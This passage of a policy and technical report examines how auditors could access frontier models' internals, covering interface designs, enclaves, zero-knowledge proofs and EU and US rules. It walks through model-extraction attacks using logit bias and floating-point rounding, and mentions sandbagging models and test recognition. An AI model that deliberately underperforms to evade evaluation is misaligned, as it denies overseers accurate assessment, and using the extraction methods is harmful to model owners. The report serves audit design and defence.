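log entry:      audit 12, request 2, time, full text of the program
```

Only two numbers leave the server. An auditor can invent a method nobody anticipated and use it the same day, even if it needs gradients or training. NNsight already supports this kind of work on open models.

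The same freedom makes a program harder to check before it runs. Garcon accepted any Python code, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say makes it unsafe for several users to share a model. An intervention graph is safer because it consists of known operations that the server can inspect. But NNsight (2026) switched to sending source code in its January update, so that users and servers could run different versions of Python. A company that accepted outsiders' code would have to confine it, perhaps in a sealed environment. Programs can also be hard to write, and the developers of vLLM-Lens found intervention graphs difficult to debug.

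Auditors who send programs still need standard names for a model's parts. NNsight programs use each model's own names, so a program written for Llama won't run on GPT-2 without changes. An auditor of a closed model might not know those names.

**Ready-made functions.** The auditor asks for a result, and the company's software handles the details.

```
ILLUSTRATION 3: score a probe
model version:  Example-70B, release 3, weights fingerprint 7f3a91
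location:       residual stream after layer 40, counting from 1
tokens:         average over each reply
operation:      score probe "lies-2" on 3,000 replies
precision:      16-bit for the model, 32-bit for the scores
log entry:      audit 12, request 3, time, fingerprint of the probe
```

The result is 3,000 scores, which take up 12 KB, while the averaged activations for the same replies would take up 49 MB. The company reveals less and can change its software without affecting the auditor's request.

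But someone has to train the probe first, which requires either the activations or another function that trains a probe on the auditor's examples. Even a simple function can need a lot of preparation. IBM's tool returns one score for the risk of prompt injection, but its sample configuration lists 41 sets of attention weights to read, all specific to one IBM model. Ko and colleagues leave it to the user to find them. If the company being audited were the only one able to do this, auditors would depend on its choices.

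Functions also cover only established methods. An auditor who receives only a score can't tell whether a strange result comes from the model, the probe or a bug. Functions would be more trustworthy if auditors could request the activations for a random sample of replies and calculate some scores themselves.

| | Fixed points | Program | Functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New methods | Only those that use listed points and operations | Most | Only after someone adds a function |
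| Data sent to the auditor | Most | Little, if the program summarises it | Least |
| Checking a request in advance | Easy | Hard | Easy |
| Comparing companies | Easy, once names and settings match | Needs shared names | Needs identical functions |
| Main burden | Auditor's storage and time | Company's security | Trust in the company's code |

All three illustrations have the same location field, which is the strongest technical argument for starting with named points. A company could add functions or programs later using the same names. Starting with functions would be quicker for a single kind of audit, but the same function might read a slightly different point in each company's model.

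### Fixing a standard while methods change

The tools are still changing quickly. TransformerLens has renamed its hook points, and NNsight has changed how it sends experiments to NDIF. Undercurrent supports only one minor version of vLLM because it relies on internal details that vLLM's developers could change without notice. A standard that copied any of these tools today would probably be out of date within a year.

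Most of these changes affected code and formats. The residual stream itself has been a standard place to read transformers since at least 2021, and tools from different teams still use it. When TransformerLens renamed the state entering a layer, its developers kept the old name as an alias that returns the same numbers. A standard could likewise number its versions and keep old names working for a long period.

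Early standardisation could also lead companies to treat the minimum as enough. If the standard covered only the residual stream, a company might refuse a request for router scores even when an audit of a mixture-of-experts model needed them. The standard could reduce this risk by requiring companies to list the other access points in their models and give them stable names. Auditors would then know what to ask for, although the list would reveal something about the model's design.

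But waiting to set a standard makes mistakes like the missing addition in vLLM harder to notice, because nobody else runs the same test. Standardising the residual stream, the outputs of the attention and feed-forward steps, and the logits would carry little risk of locking in a bad design. Router scores, recurrent summaries and functions built on recent methods are better left as optional extensions until several teams have used them on different models.

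A good trial would have two companies and one outside team implement the same short list of points, with the outside team using an open model. Auditors would send all three the same requests for reading, steering and patching, and run the test that copies a whole state from one prompt to another. If the companies could pass without changing how they serve customers, the remaining obstacles to a basic interface would mostly concern security and willingness. If they couldn't, the failures would show which parts of the standard were too closely tied to the open models researchers developed them on.

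## Whether internals can be opened without giving the model away

Even a company that could easily build a common interface might refuse, because outsiders could use it to copy part of the model or to get help with something harmful. Auditors also need to keep their tests secret, since a company that sees them can train the model to pass. The size of these risks depends on which values leave the server, how many leave, and who receives them.

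### What logits have given away

A model produces its logits by multiplying the final token's list of numbers by a table of weights called the output layer. That list is much shorter than the vocabulary, so the logits can't all vary independently. Suppose the toy network scored three words instead of one, with logits h1 − 2·h2, h1 + h2 and 2·h1 − h2. Input 3 gives (2, 8, 10) and input 1 gives (2, 2, 4). The third logit is always the sum of the other two, because all three are computed from two hidden values. Someone who collected enough logits could work out that there were two hidden values without reading either of them.

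Meta's LLaMA 65B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 8,192, meaning that it uses 8,192 hidden values per token. An outsider who collected 8,192 independent lists of logits would find that every further list was a weighted sum of those, so counting the independent lists gives the width. The lists also determine the output layer, except for an unknown mixing of the hidden values.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this fact against commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). No company showed users all the logits, but OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let users add a number, called a logit bias, to any token's logit. The researchers could add the same large bias to four unlikely tokens, which lifted them into the top five alongside the token that normally ranked first. Subtracting that token's log-probability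 and the bias from each of the other four log-probabilities gave four relative logits per query.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

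OpenAI had approved the tests and confirmed that all five widths were correct. It asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5, which suggests that it considered even a model's width worth protecting.

Carlini and colleagues' method steals a model's output layer, which holds about 0.4% of the weights in LLaMA 65B. The method stops there because the earlier layers contain steps that aren't simple multiplications. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. The method also reveals the model's width, which is useful to a competitor mostly as a clue to the model's total size.

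The researchers' web summary, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), says they warned the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its API after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI changed its own on 3 March 2024. Both limited queries that combined a logit bias with log-probabilities. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so its models weren't vulnerable. The changes made the attack more expensive but not impossible. With a bias and no log-probabilities, an attacker can still find a token's relative logit by adjusting the bias until the model outputs that token. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 before.

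Even that version recovered only the differences between logits, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) recovered that amount from rounding errors. In a common 32-bit format, the gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at 32, so when a bias pushes two logits past 32, which token wins can depend on how large the logits originally were. If the attacker knows the rough range of the logits and the server always picks the top token, 52 queries are enough to recover two logits exactly. The method worked on all 128 test inputs to a small Qwen model in each of three popular server programs.

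Chen and Gong propose subtracting the largest logit from every logit before adding the bias. In their tests, this removed the extra leak without changing which tokens scored highest. The differences between logits remain visible, however, and still reveal the model's width.

*What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that many companies now return scores for the 20 most likely tokens, and *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) describes 20 as the usual limit. Without a logit bias, 20 scores are far too few to find the model's width by Carlini's method. But in *What do your logits know?*, probes given only the top 20 logits reliably recovered many attributes of the input. An auditor who replays customers' conversations could therefore learn private details from the scores even if the company withheld the text.

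### What deeper access could give away

Anyone who can read a layer's activations can learn the layer's width by counting the numbers. Some activations also reveal weights. In many models, the state entering the first layer is the list of numbers the model looks up for each token, so an auditor could copy the whole lookup table by sending every token in the vocabulary once.

Readings from both sides of a multiplication reveal just as much. In the toy network, the hidden values (6, 2) and (2, 0) both produce an output of 2. If the output is *a*·h1 + *b*·h2, then 6*a* + 2*b* = 2 and 2*a* = 2, so two readings are enough to recover the last line's weights, *a* = 1 and *b* = −2. In a large model, recovering the weights, apart from rounding, would take about as many independent readings as the multiplication has inputs. Gradients can reveal the weights even faster. The gradient of the toy network's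 output with respect to its hidden values is (1, −2), the same pair of weights.

These examples are a reason to be careful about which points an interface exposes, but they don't show that an auditor could reconstruct a frontier model. An attention step, a feed-forward step and several simple functions separate one reading of the residual stream from the next, and no one can undo all of that by solving a few equations. Carlini and colleagues note that methods for copying entire networks work only on small, simple ones. Charnock and colleagues warn that activations and gradients might let evaluators recover "even weights", but the work they cite recovered the final layer of a model whose other layers were already public, which is much easier than recovering a whole model.

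Distillation is a more practical way to copy what a model can do. The imitator trains a second model on the first one's replies and needs no internals. Log-probabilities help because they show how likely the alternative tokens were, and raw chain of thought probably helps even more. Any large customer can already collect replies in bulk, so the extra risk from an audit depends on how many log-probabilities and how much chain of thought it produces, which a company can limit. Carlini and colleagues left open whether their attack was any more dangerous than distillation.

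An auditor could misuse a model with reduced safeguards, such as one that never refuses, without copying it. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who asks such a model for help with a cyberattack. Fine-tuning services carry the same risk. Honest evaluators could also leak the training data and tricks they used to get around a model's safeguards.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that auditors' own secrets have received less attention. A hosted interface could expose more of these secrets. A prompt shows the company one question, but an uploaded probe or steering vector shows which internal signal the auditor relies on, and the company could train the model to suppress that signal.

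### What each safeguard costs the audit

Carlini and colleagues suggest limiting how many biased queries a user can make about each prompt. On a public service, people can get around such quotas by opening more accounts. Quotas should work better in audits, where the company knows who each user is. But it is hard to choose what to count, because finding a rare failure can take tens of thousands of queries, and a low limit on queries would ruin the audit.

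For logits, a company could instead limit how many different tokens an auditor can see. The auditor would name, say, 100 tokens at the start and get their exact logits for any number of prompts. Lists of 100 numbers can't have more than 100 independent directions, so they can't reveal a model's width if it is in the thousands. This would suit an audit that compares "yes" with "no" or tracks a few harmful words, but not an open-ended search for strange replies.

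**Coarser outputs.** Rounding the scores or showing only the top 20 would hide a harmful token that ranks below twentieth. Adding random noise would force the auditor to do more runs. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a patch changes a logit by 0.1, the auditor would need about 450 runs with the patch and 450 without it for the change to be three times its standard error. An attacker could also average out the noise, so it does little to protect the model without a quota on runs.

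Carlini and colleagues also propose a defence that disguises the model's width by adding fake dimensions to the output layer. They made a small GPT-2 model with a width of 768 look like one with 1,024. That may be reasonable on a public service, but a company shouldn't give its auditors false readings.

A company could return probe scores or averages and keep the activations on its servers. This offers less protection if the auditor chooses the probes, because enough well-chosen probes reveal the activations themselves. In the toy network, the probe (1, 0) returns h1 and the probe (0, 1) returns h2. On a model with a width of 8,192, 8,192 well-chosen probes would reveal every activation at the point being probed. It is therefore sensible to limit the number of different probes. Ten probes run on a million replies reveal only ten numbers per reply, which is enough for most audits.

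Averages have a similar weakness, because an auditor could request the average activations over 1,000 replies, then over the same replies minus one, and calculate the activations for the missing reply. To prevent this, a company would have to refuse requests for averages over groups that overlap almost completely. A legitimate auditor who found a suspicious average would then need special permission to look at single replies.

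Logging every request helps a company notice attempts to copy its model, but it also shows the company the auditor's tests. The company could instead keep only a count of requests and a fingerprint of each, and let the auditor reveal the contents if there is a dispute, but it would then be slower to notice copying.

**Vetting and contracts.** Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, rank threats to remote audits by how much skill and malice each one requires. The threats range from government spies who steal the weights to someone who posts an access key online by accident. Background checks do little about accidents. Accounts that expire automatically and give access only to what the audit needs are more useful, and their main drawback for the auditor is some delay. Confidentiality agreements have a more serious drawback if they stop auditors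 from reporting danger, so Tlaie and Farrell want them to leave whistleblower protections intact.

Tlaie and Farrell consider on-site work the most secure arrangement because the company controls the equipment. In early 2025 they called it unfeasible without an international agreement, since governments might suspect foreign inspectors of spying, and recommended voluntary visits in the meantime. METR has since worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI, so such visits are possible. On-site work doesn't hide the auditor's tests from the company, and only a few people can take part.

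### How a sealed environment works

A sealed environment is meant to protect both sides at once. The usual kind, a trusted execution environment or secure enclave, uses processors that encrypt their memory so that even the owner of the machine can't read what is running. An audit in one would go as follows:

1. The company calculates a fingerprint of the model's weights and commits to it, for example by publishing it.
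2. The auditor writes the test code, using a mock model and mock data. Both sides check the code and agree on what results may leave.
3. The hardware starts the agreed software and signs a report of what it has loaded, a step called attestation. Each side checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates.
4. The company sends the encrypted weights and the auditor sends the encrypted tests. Software inside recalculates the fingerprint to confirm that these are the promised weights.
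5. The code runs, the agreed results leave, and the environment shuts down and erases everything else.

Limiting the size of the results in the last step strongly protects the model's weights, even if the company misses something in the code. Llama 3 70B takes up about 140 GB at two bytes per weight, so a malicious program that hid the weights in 12 KB result files would need almost 12 million files. It is harder to protect small secrets such as the model's width, which fits in two bytes.

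*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot by the non-profit OpenMined with staff from Anthropic and what was then the UK AI Safety Institute. The model was GPT-2, which is public, and the secret test data were five rows from a biology dataset. Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the code and returning the results took 71 seconds of that. The pilot didn't hide the model's architecture from the researcher, but a company would probably want to hide it when testing a proprietary model.

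The first test with real secrets on both sides came in August 2026. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute each tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts. The evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or replies. Google had previously relied on contracts and promises not to log evaluators' prompts (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). NIST, the US standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on secure evaluations.

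The Gemini pilot is good evidence that a company will put a commercial model in a sealed environment. It is weaker evidence about opening internals, because the evaluators only sent prompts and scored replies. Flash-Lite is also one of Google's smaller models, and the test ran in Google's own cloud. The encryption is meant to work regardless of who owns the machines, but someone who can physically tamper with the hardware has more ways to attack it. A neutral data centre would be a better place for a high-stakes audit.

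When Tlaie and Farrell reviewed the technology, they considered it the most promising way to keep a model secret but didn't know whether it could handle models with billions of weights. Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) showed in *KNOX* that it can, by running AI agents inside sealed Intel and Nvidia hardware using models with 8 to 14 billion weights. KNOX checks each action an agent proposes against a list of permitted ones and records the result. Every record includes a fingerprint of the one before, so deleting or changing a record breaks the chain. The hardware signs a summary of the whole chain in about four milliseconds.

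This checking and signing added less than 1% to the running time. That figure excludes the slowdown from the sealed hardware itself, which Duddu and colleagues put at under 7% based on earlier benchmarks. With slowdowns this small, speed is no longer a good reason to refuse a sealed audit of a model this size.

Security is a better reason for caution. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that someone who controls the machine might infer secrets from timing or memory use. They exclude physical attacks from their analysis, although recent ones have extracted secrets by intercepting signals between the processor and its memory. A frontier model would also need many processors working together, and Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between processors could leak information about the model.

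### Proofs that don't depend on hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove the result of a calculation without revealing the numbers that went into it. For example, the company could prove that a model with a certain fingerprint gave a certain reply, while keeping the weights secret. The auditor has to trust the mathematics but not a chip manufacturer.

The drawback is that proofs are slow to produce. In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) tested a model with 110 weights that normally takes about five microseconds to run. Proving one result took about 0.6 seconds, more than 100,000 times as long. Proving a result from their largest model, an image classifier with 3.5 million weights, took about eight seconds. Llama 3 70B is 20,000 times larger and would need a separate calculation for each token.

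| Method | Largest model in these tests | Time | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed hardware | 14 billion weights in KNOX; Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, size unpublished, in Google's pilot | Under 1% for KNOX's checks, plus under 7% for the hardware | The chip makers, and that no one has tampered with the machine |
| Zero-knowledge proof | 3.5 million weights | About 8 seconds per result | The cryptography |
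| Computation split between several parties, with spot checks | 7 billion weights | 22 seconds per token | That the parties don't collude |

The last row comes from earlier work that Scaramuzza and colleagues cite. At that speed, a 1,000-token reply would take about six hours.

A company can reduce the computation needed by proving only a random sample of its results. In Scaramuzza and colleagues' smallest test, proving one result in a thousand lowered the average computation per result to about 300 times that of an ordinary run, but left the other 999 without proof. For now, zero-knowledge proofs suit small models that make important decisions, such as credit scoring, but aren't a realistic way to audit a large language model's activations.

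### Whether the model and its activations are real

Hiding a model from an auditor and stopping the company from cheating are separate problems. Scaramuzza and colleagues mention Volkswagen, whose cars ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test. An AI company could likewise give auditors a safer model than the one its customers use, or send them made-up activations. Goyal and colleagues' swapped-answer test showed how hard such cheating can be to detect from predictions alone.

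If the company commits to a fingerprint of its weights before the audit, it can't switch to different weights later without anyone noticing, as long as the auditor can check the fingerprint inside a sealed environment or through a proof. But the fingerprint only identifies a file, and the company could still run a different file for its customers. The service's behavior also depends on the system prompts and filters the company adds. In addition, a copy of the same model with its weights stored to fewer digits has a different fingerprint.

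*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes closing this gap by running the public service in sealed hardware too. The auditor's results would go into a public registry, and users could check that the model answering them was the one in the registry. A prototype ran standard safety benchmarks on Llama 3.1. The proposal makes sense, but a company would have to run every customer-facing server this way and update the registry whenever it changed the model.

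An easier check is to replay prompts. The auditor opens an ordinary customer account, sends the same prompts to the public service and the audited model, and compares the log-probabilities. Rounding normally causes small differences. If the company sent 1% of its customers' requests to a different model, 300 random requests would have a 95% chance of reaching it at least once. The auditor would still have to notice the difference, and the prompts would have to look like normal use so that the company couldn't single them out.

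Fake activations need a different check. Testing whether the reported activations lead to the reported output isn't enough. In the toy network, input 3 has true hidden values of (6, 2) and an output of 2. A company that instead reported (2, 0), the hidden values for input 1, would pass the test because they also give 2.

Rerunning a random sample somewhere the company doesn't control would be more reliable. During the audit, the company would commit to fingerprints of the weights and of every set of activations it sent. The auditor would then pick some requests at random, rerun them with the committed weights in a sealed environment, and compare the results. If 1% of the sets of activations were fake, checking 300 would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. If 10% were fake, checking 29 would be enough.

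The two runs would rarely match exactly, so the auditor would have to compare the numbers themselves and allow small differences. A company could then make tiny changes undetected, but it couldn't replace one input's activations with another's. The larger weakness is that random checks would probably miss a company that faked only one crucial reading in a million. Auditors should therefore always rerun the readings their conclusions depend on, as well as a random sample.

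### What companies can offer now

| Operation | What could go wrong | A reasonable offer today |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, and editing the chain of thought | Distillation | Remote access with a generous quota |
| Log-probabilities and logits | Revealing the width or output layer | The top 20, plus a fixed list of tokens for each audit |
| Probe scores and averages | Reconstructing activations | Remote access with a limit on different probes |
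| Steering and patching between layers | Misuse, and revealing the auditor's methods | Remote access for vetted auditors, with activations kept on the server |
| Raw residual stream | Revealing the width and helping imitators | Small samples for vetted auditors, and larger amounts on site |
| Fine-tuning, and models with reduced safeguards | Misuse | Vetted auditors only, with altered copies kept on the server and deleted afterwards |
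| Gradients | Revealing weights | Use inside approved functions, such as a search for harmful prompts |
| Values inside a layer, and arbitrary programs | Revealing weights and design | On site or in a sealed environment |

The first six rows include most of the operations that earlier experiments found useful. A company can offer these without letting anyone download the weights, and the worst known leak from logits exposed only one layer of a model. Fine-tuning probably needs the most supervision, although OpenAI has already sold fine-tuning for GPT-3.5. The case for withholding the operations in the last two rows from remote auditors is stronger, because some gradients and values inside a layer directly reveal weights.

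The limits in the table are informed guesses, since no one has published an attack on a complete audit interface. A company could test them by hiring two equally skilled teams to copy one of its older models. One team would get an ordinary customer account, and the other the full interface with an auditor's quotas. With the same budget, each would try to recover weights and to train the best imitation it could. If the team with the full interface did no better, the company would have little reason to withhold that interface on security grounds. If it did much better, the company could repeat the test with one operation removed at a time to find which one needed tighter limits.

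Sealed environments need a trial on a model that runs on many processors, in a data centre that neither side owns. Auditors would read and patch activations while another team tried to steal the weights and the auditors' tests. In some runs, chosen in secret, the company would swap the model or fake 1% of the activations. If the auditors caught the swaps and fakes and the attackers stole nothing, companies could reasonably let auditors run arbitrary programs as well.

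## What regulators can require and who would write the standard

The European Commission can already order an AI company to open a model's internals to evaluators, who can then run tests the company didn't choose. Most other rules on frontier AI concern what companies must write down, publish or report, and a company can meet a duty to report with documents it wrote itself.

### What the Commission can order

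The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission both kinds of power over general-purpose AI models. *Article 91*, in the Commission's online edition of the Act, lets the Commission request a company's technical documentation and "any additional information" it needs to judge whether the company complies.

*Article 92* lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, evaluate the model itself when the documents aren't enough or when it wants to investigate large-scale risks from the most capable models. The Commission can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The request must state its purpose and a deadline, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses.

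These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Before then, the AI Office could only engage with companies informally, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

"Further appropriate technical means" could cover activations, but Article 92 doesn't mention them. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, is much more specific. It allows the Commission to request:

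- APIs and "internal access";
- source code and model weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- access to "inspect and modify the system state" while using the model;
- every level of access that the company gives its employees.

The natural reading of "system state" includes activations, so the Commission could ask to read, patch and steer them. A company might argue that the phrase means only the stored conversation or an agent's files. It would gain little from that argument if the Commission also asked for the weights, because evaluators could then read, patch and steer the activations on their own.

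For each request, the Commission must issue a decision that specifies the tools, components, conditions and deadline, and access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". That wording at least partly addresses BSA's objection that the draft didn't tie access to an evaluation's purpose.

Commission staff therefore have to write a small technical specification for each decision. If they asked only for "activations", a company could choose the layer and the point within it, which is the same gap as in the proposals for hosted interfaces. The Commission could avoid this by first using Article 91 to get a description of the model's design, then naming the exact points it wants under Article 92.

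Under the regulation, the Commission can also require a company to switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators did, as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require. This protects the secrecy of the tests even if it makes copying harder for the company to notice.

Only the Commission and the experts it appoints can use these powers. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have recent agreements with frontier companies. The rule doesn't exclude them, but the evaluators with the most experience of closed models may also have the most contracts for the Commission to consider.

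### What the Code of Practice leaves open

Other outside evaluators have to rely on the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) (GPAI is general-purpose AI). Signing it is voluntary, and *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that companies may show in other ways that they comply with the Act.

Appendix 3.4 of the Code requires that teams evaluating a model, including a company's own staff, have "adequate access" to it. This includes, "as appropriate", access to activations, gradients, logits, chain of thought and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The teams must also have relevant information, such as the system prompt and past test results, and enough computing power and engineering support.

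Appendix 3.5 also requires companies to bring in independent external evaluators and give them adequate access, information and time under the terms of Appendix 3.4. External evaluators can therefore cite the same list as internal ones, although the company may need to run background checks on anyone who could reach unreleased weights. The company can't store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without their permission.

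Appendix 3.4 of the Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time to design, run and analyse most evaluations. Appendix 3.5 uses the same figure as an example of how long a company might keep open a public call for evaluators. If the company searches early and still can't appoint anyone qualified, it may proceed without them, but it must take the added uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

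A company can also skip external evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on quick benchmarks. A model that deliberately underperformed could meet that condition, so the reliability of the benchmark comparison depends largely on how hard the company tries to bring out the model's full ability.

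The hardest question is when access to activations or gradients is "appropriate". The Code's glossary defines the word as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. It defines best practice as what the companies that provide the models accept as best. If none of them gives outsiders access to gradients, an evaluator will struggle to show that best practice requires that access.

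The glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, which helps evaluators, but "as appropriate" makes each item in that minimum conditional. Under Charnock and colleagues' mapping of access levels to the Code, a company could follow best practice while letting evaluators query the model but not access its internals.

Other duties in the Code are harder to meet that way. Appendix 3.2 requires at least state-of-the-art techniques for minimising the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for instance by sandbagging. It lists fine-tuning among the methods. Apollo Research (2026) cites this duty to argue for deeper access. The argument is strongest for fine-tuning access, given the results of the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging games.

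Evaluators must also be able to match the methods that realistic attackers would use to bring out a model's abilities. A company that sells fine-tuning to its customers would therefore find it hard to justify withholding fine-tuning from evaluators. If the company did withhold it, the AI Office could ask why, because the Code requires companies to keep track of their reasons for relying on a particular practice.

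### Reporting and auditing in the United States

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are mainly about disclosure. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. It doesn't specify what those third parties must be able to do with a model, so a company could comply by truthfully reporting that the third parties only sent prompts.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would go further by requiring outside reviews. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of company, each with all the duties of the tiers below it:

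| Tier | Threshold | Outside review |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | None |
| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years | A yearly audit of whether the company follows its own safety framework |
| Very large | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years | Continuing assessment of whether its safeguards are adequate |

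Very large developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. According to the summary, this verifier would have "access to unredacted materials, records, and assessments at any time". This strong right to documents would let a verifier read the company's own report on steering a model, for example, but it doesn't clearly let the verifier steer the model and check the result.

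The Commerce Department could fill this gap. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give an official there 180 days to set minimum requirements for assessments, which could include access to activations or fine-tuning. Applicants for a verifier's licence would have to describe their methods and how they would keep them up to date. The department would have to revoke the licence of a verifier whose methods became obsolete.

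This pressures the verifier to keep up, although the company controls access. A verifier might know that it needs to steer a model but lack the access to do so. The minimum requirements should therefore cover what companies must provide as well as what verifiers must do.

The bill would also bar a company from hiring an auditor for its yearly audit if either had a financial interest in the other. For example, Goodfire could not do Anthropic's yearly audit, because Anthropic has invested in Goodfire.

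The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the same areas as the federal rules, including independent verification. So if Commerce left out model internals, California couldn't add them in its own auditing law. According to the summary, this clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Representative Suhas Subramanyam then pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models after the Hugging Face break-in (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

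OpenAI supports the bill, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports. This helps the case for mandatory audits, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to giving auditors any particular access to its models' internals.

### Voluntary standards

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. As Charnock and colleagues quote it, evaluators need "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The access required therefore depends on the question under study. An evaluator measuring how often a chatbot gives wrong answers might need only queries, while one checking whether the chatbot recognises tests could ask for activations. But the evaluator and the company still have to agree on what is sufficient, and the company can refuse the evaluation.

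Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | What it involves | Brundage and colleagues' view in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice | A baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More private information, less reliance on the company's word, and a wider look at the company | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
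| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Access would grow with the level. The levels are a good way to tell an insurer or customer how far to trust a result, but they would be a poor specification for an interface. Auditors might be able to steer the model in one AAL-2 audit but not in another, because the first examined the model's behaviour and the second mostly examined security. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold. For instance, an audit that relied on a probe should lapse if the company retrains the model and nobody rechecks the probe.

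Readers would need to know the details of the auditors' access as well as its level. An audit card, a short form published with the audit, could record them. For work on internals, it should list the exact model version, the operations the auditors used, the layers and tokens they could reach, any limits on requests, and anything the company refused. The refusals matter most, because if a report never mentions fine-tuning, readers can't tell whether the auditors didn't need it or asked for it and were turned down.

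Even full disclosure of access wouldn't show that auditors used the evidence well. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) tested this with a small language model that wrote audit reports on 60 passages of AI law and policy. The model received bundles of evidence, some of which described a second model's activations. Reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5. Higher scores are better in every column except the last.

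| Evidence supplied with the passage | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected quotations and notes | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Evidence from internals | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |

Reports written with evidence from internals contained about 10 citations each, compared with 4 for those written with quotations and notes. But when Yoo secretly swapped in the internal evidence from a different passage, the reports still contained nearly 10. Of those 60 reports, 39 were largely correct about the passage but seriously misused the evidence, and only 3 of the 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak.

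The experiment is weak evidence of how useful activations are for auditing an AI model, because the auditing model had only 7 billion parameters and could answer mostly from the passage. The result is more useful as a warning that technical evidence can make a report look thorough without supporting its conclusions. Regulators could adapt Yoo's swap to check for this. If an auditor reaches the same conclusion with another model's activations, the activations weren't the reason for it.

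### Three ways to write the duty

A law could list the functions a company must provide, require access parity, or require enough access for evaluators to carry out a stated test. A clause in each form might read:

- **Named list:** "Evaluators shall be able to read and replace the residual stream after any layer."
- **Parity:** "Evaluators shall have any access to the model that the company's employees have."
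- **Performance duty:** "Evaluators shall have enough access to determine whether recognising a test changes the model's behaviour."

The EU regulation lists kinds of access, mentions the access that employees have, and forbids constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". These three approaches differ in how well they would hold up over time and in how easily a company could comply with the wording without helping the auditor.

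| | Named list | Parity | Performance duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it ages | Quickly, as methods and designs change | Keeps up with the company's own methods, but gets weaker if the company does less | Slowly, unless the stated test stops working |
| Compliance in form only | A slow or badly documented function | Moving sensitive work to staff whom the rule doesn't cover | Claiming that a weaker test is enough |
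| What a regulator has to check | Whether each function works | What employees can do | Whether evaluators can reach a sound answer |
| Who could maintain it | A technical standards group | Inspectors with access to the company | A public institute that can run the tests |

**Named lists.** A list of required functions is easy to enforce when a company leaves one out, but much harder to enforce when the company provides one that is nearly useless. Suppose an auditor needs activations from 3,000 replies and the company processes one reply every ten minutes. Collecting them would take about three weeks of nonstop running, most of a 20-business-day audit. This is why the EU regulation lets the Commission set a minimum speed. A list should also come with tests of each function, so that a company can't comply by returning the wrong numbers.

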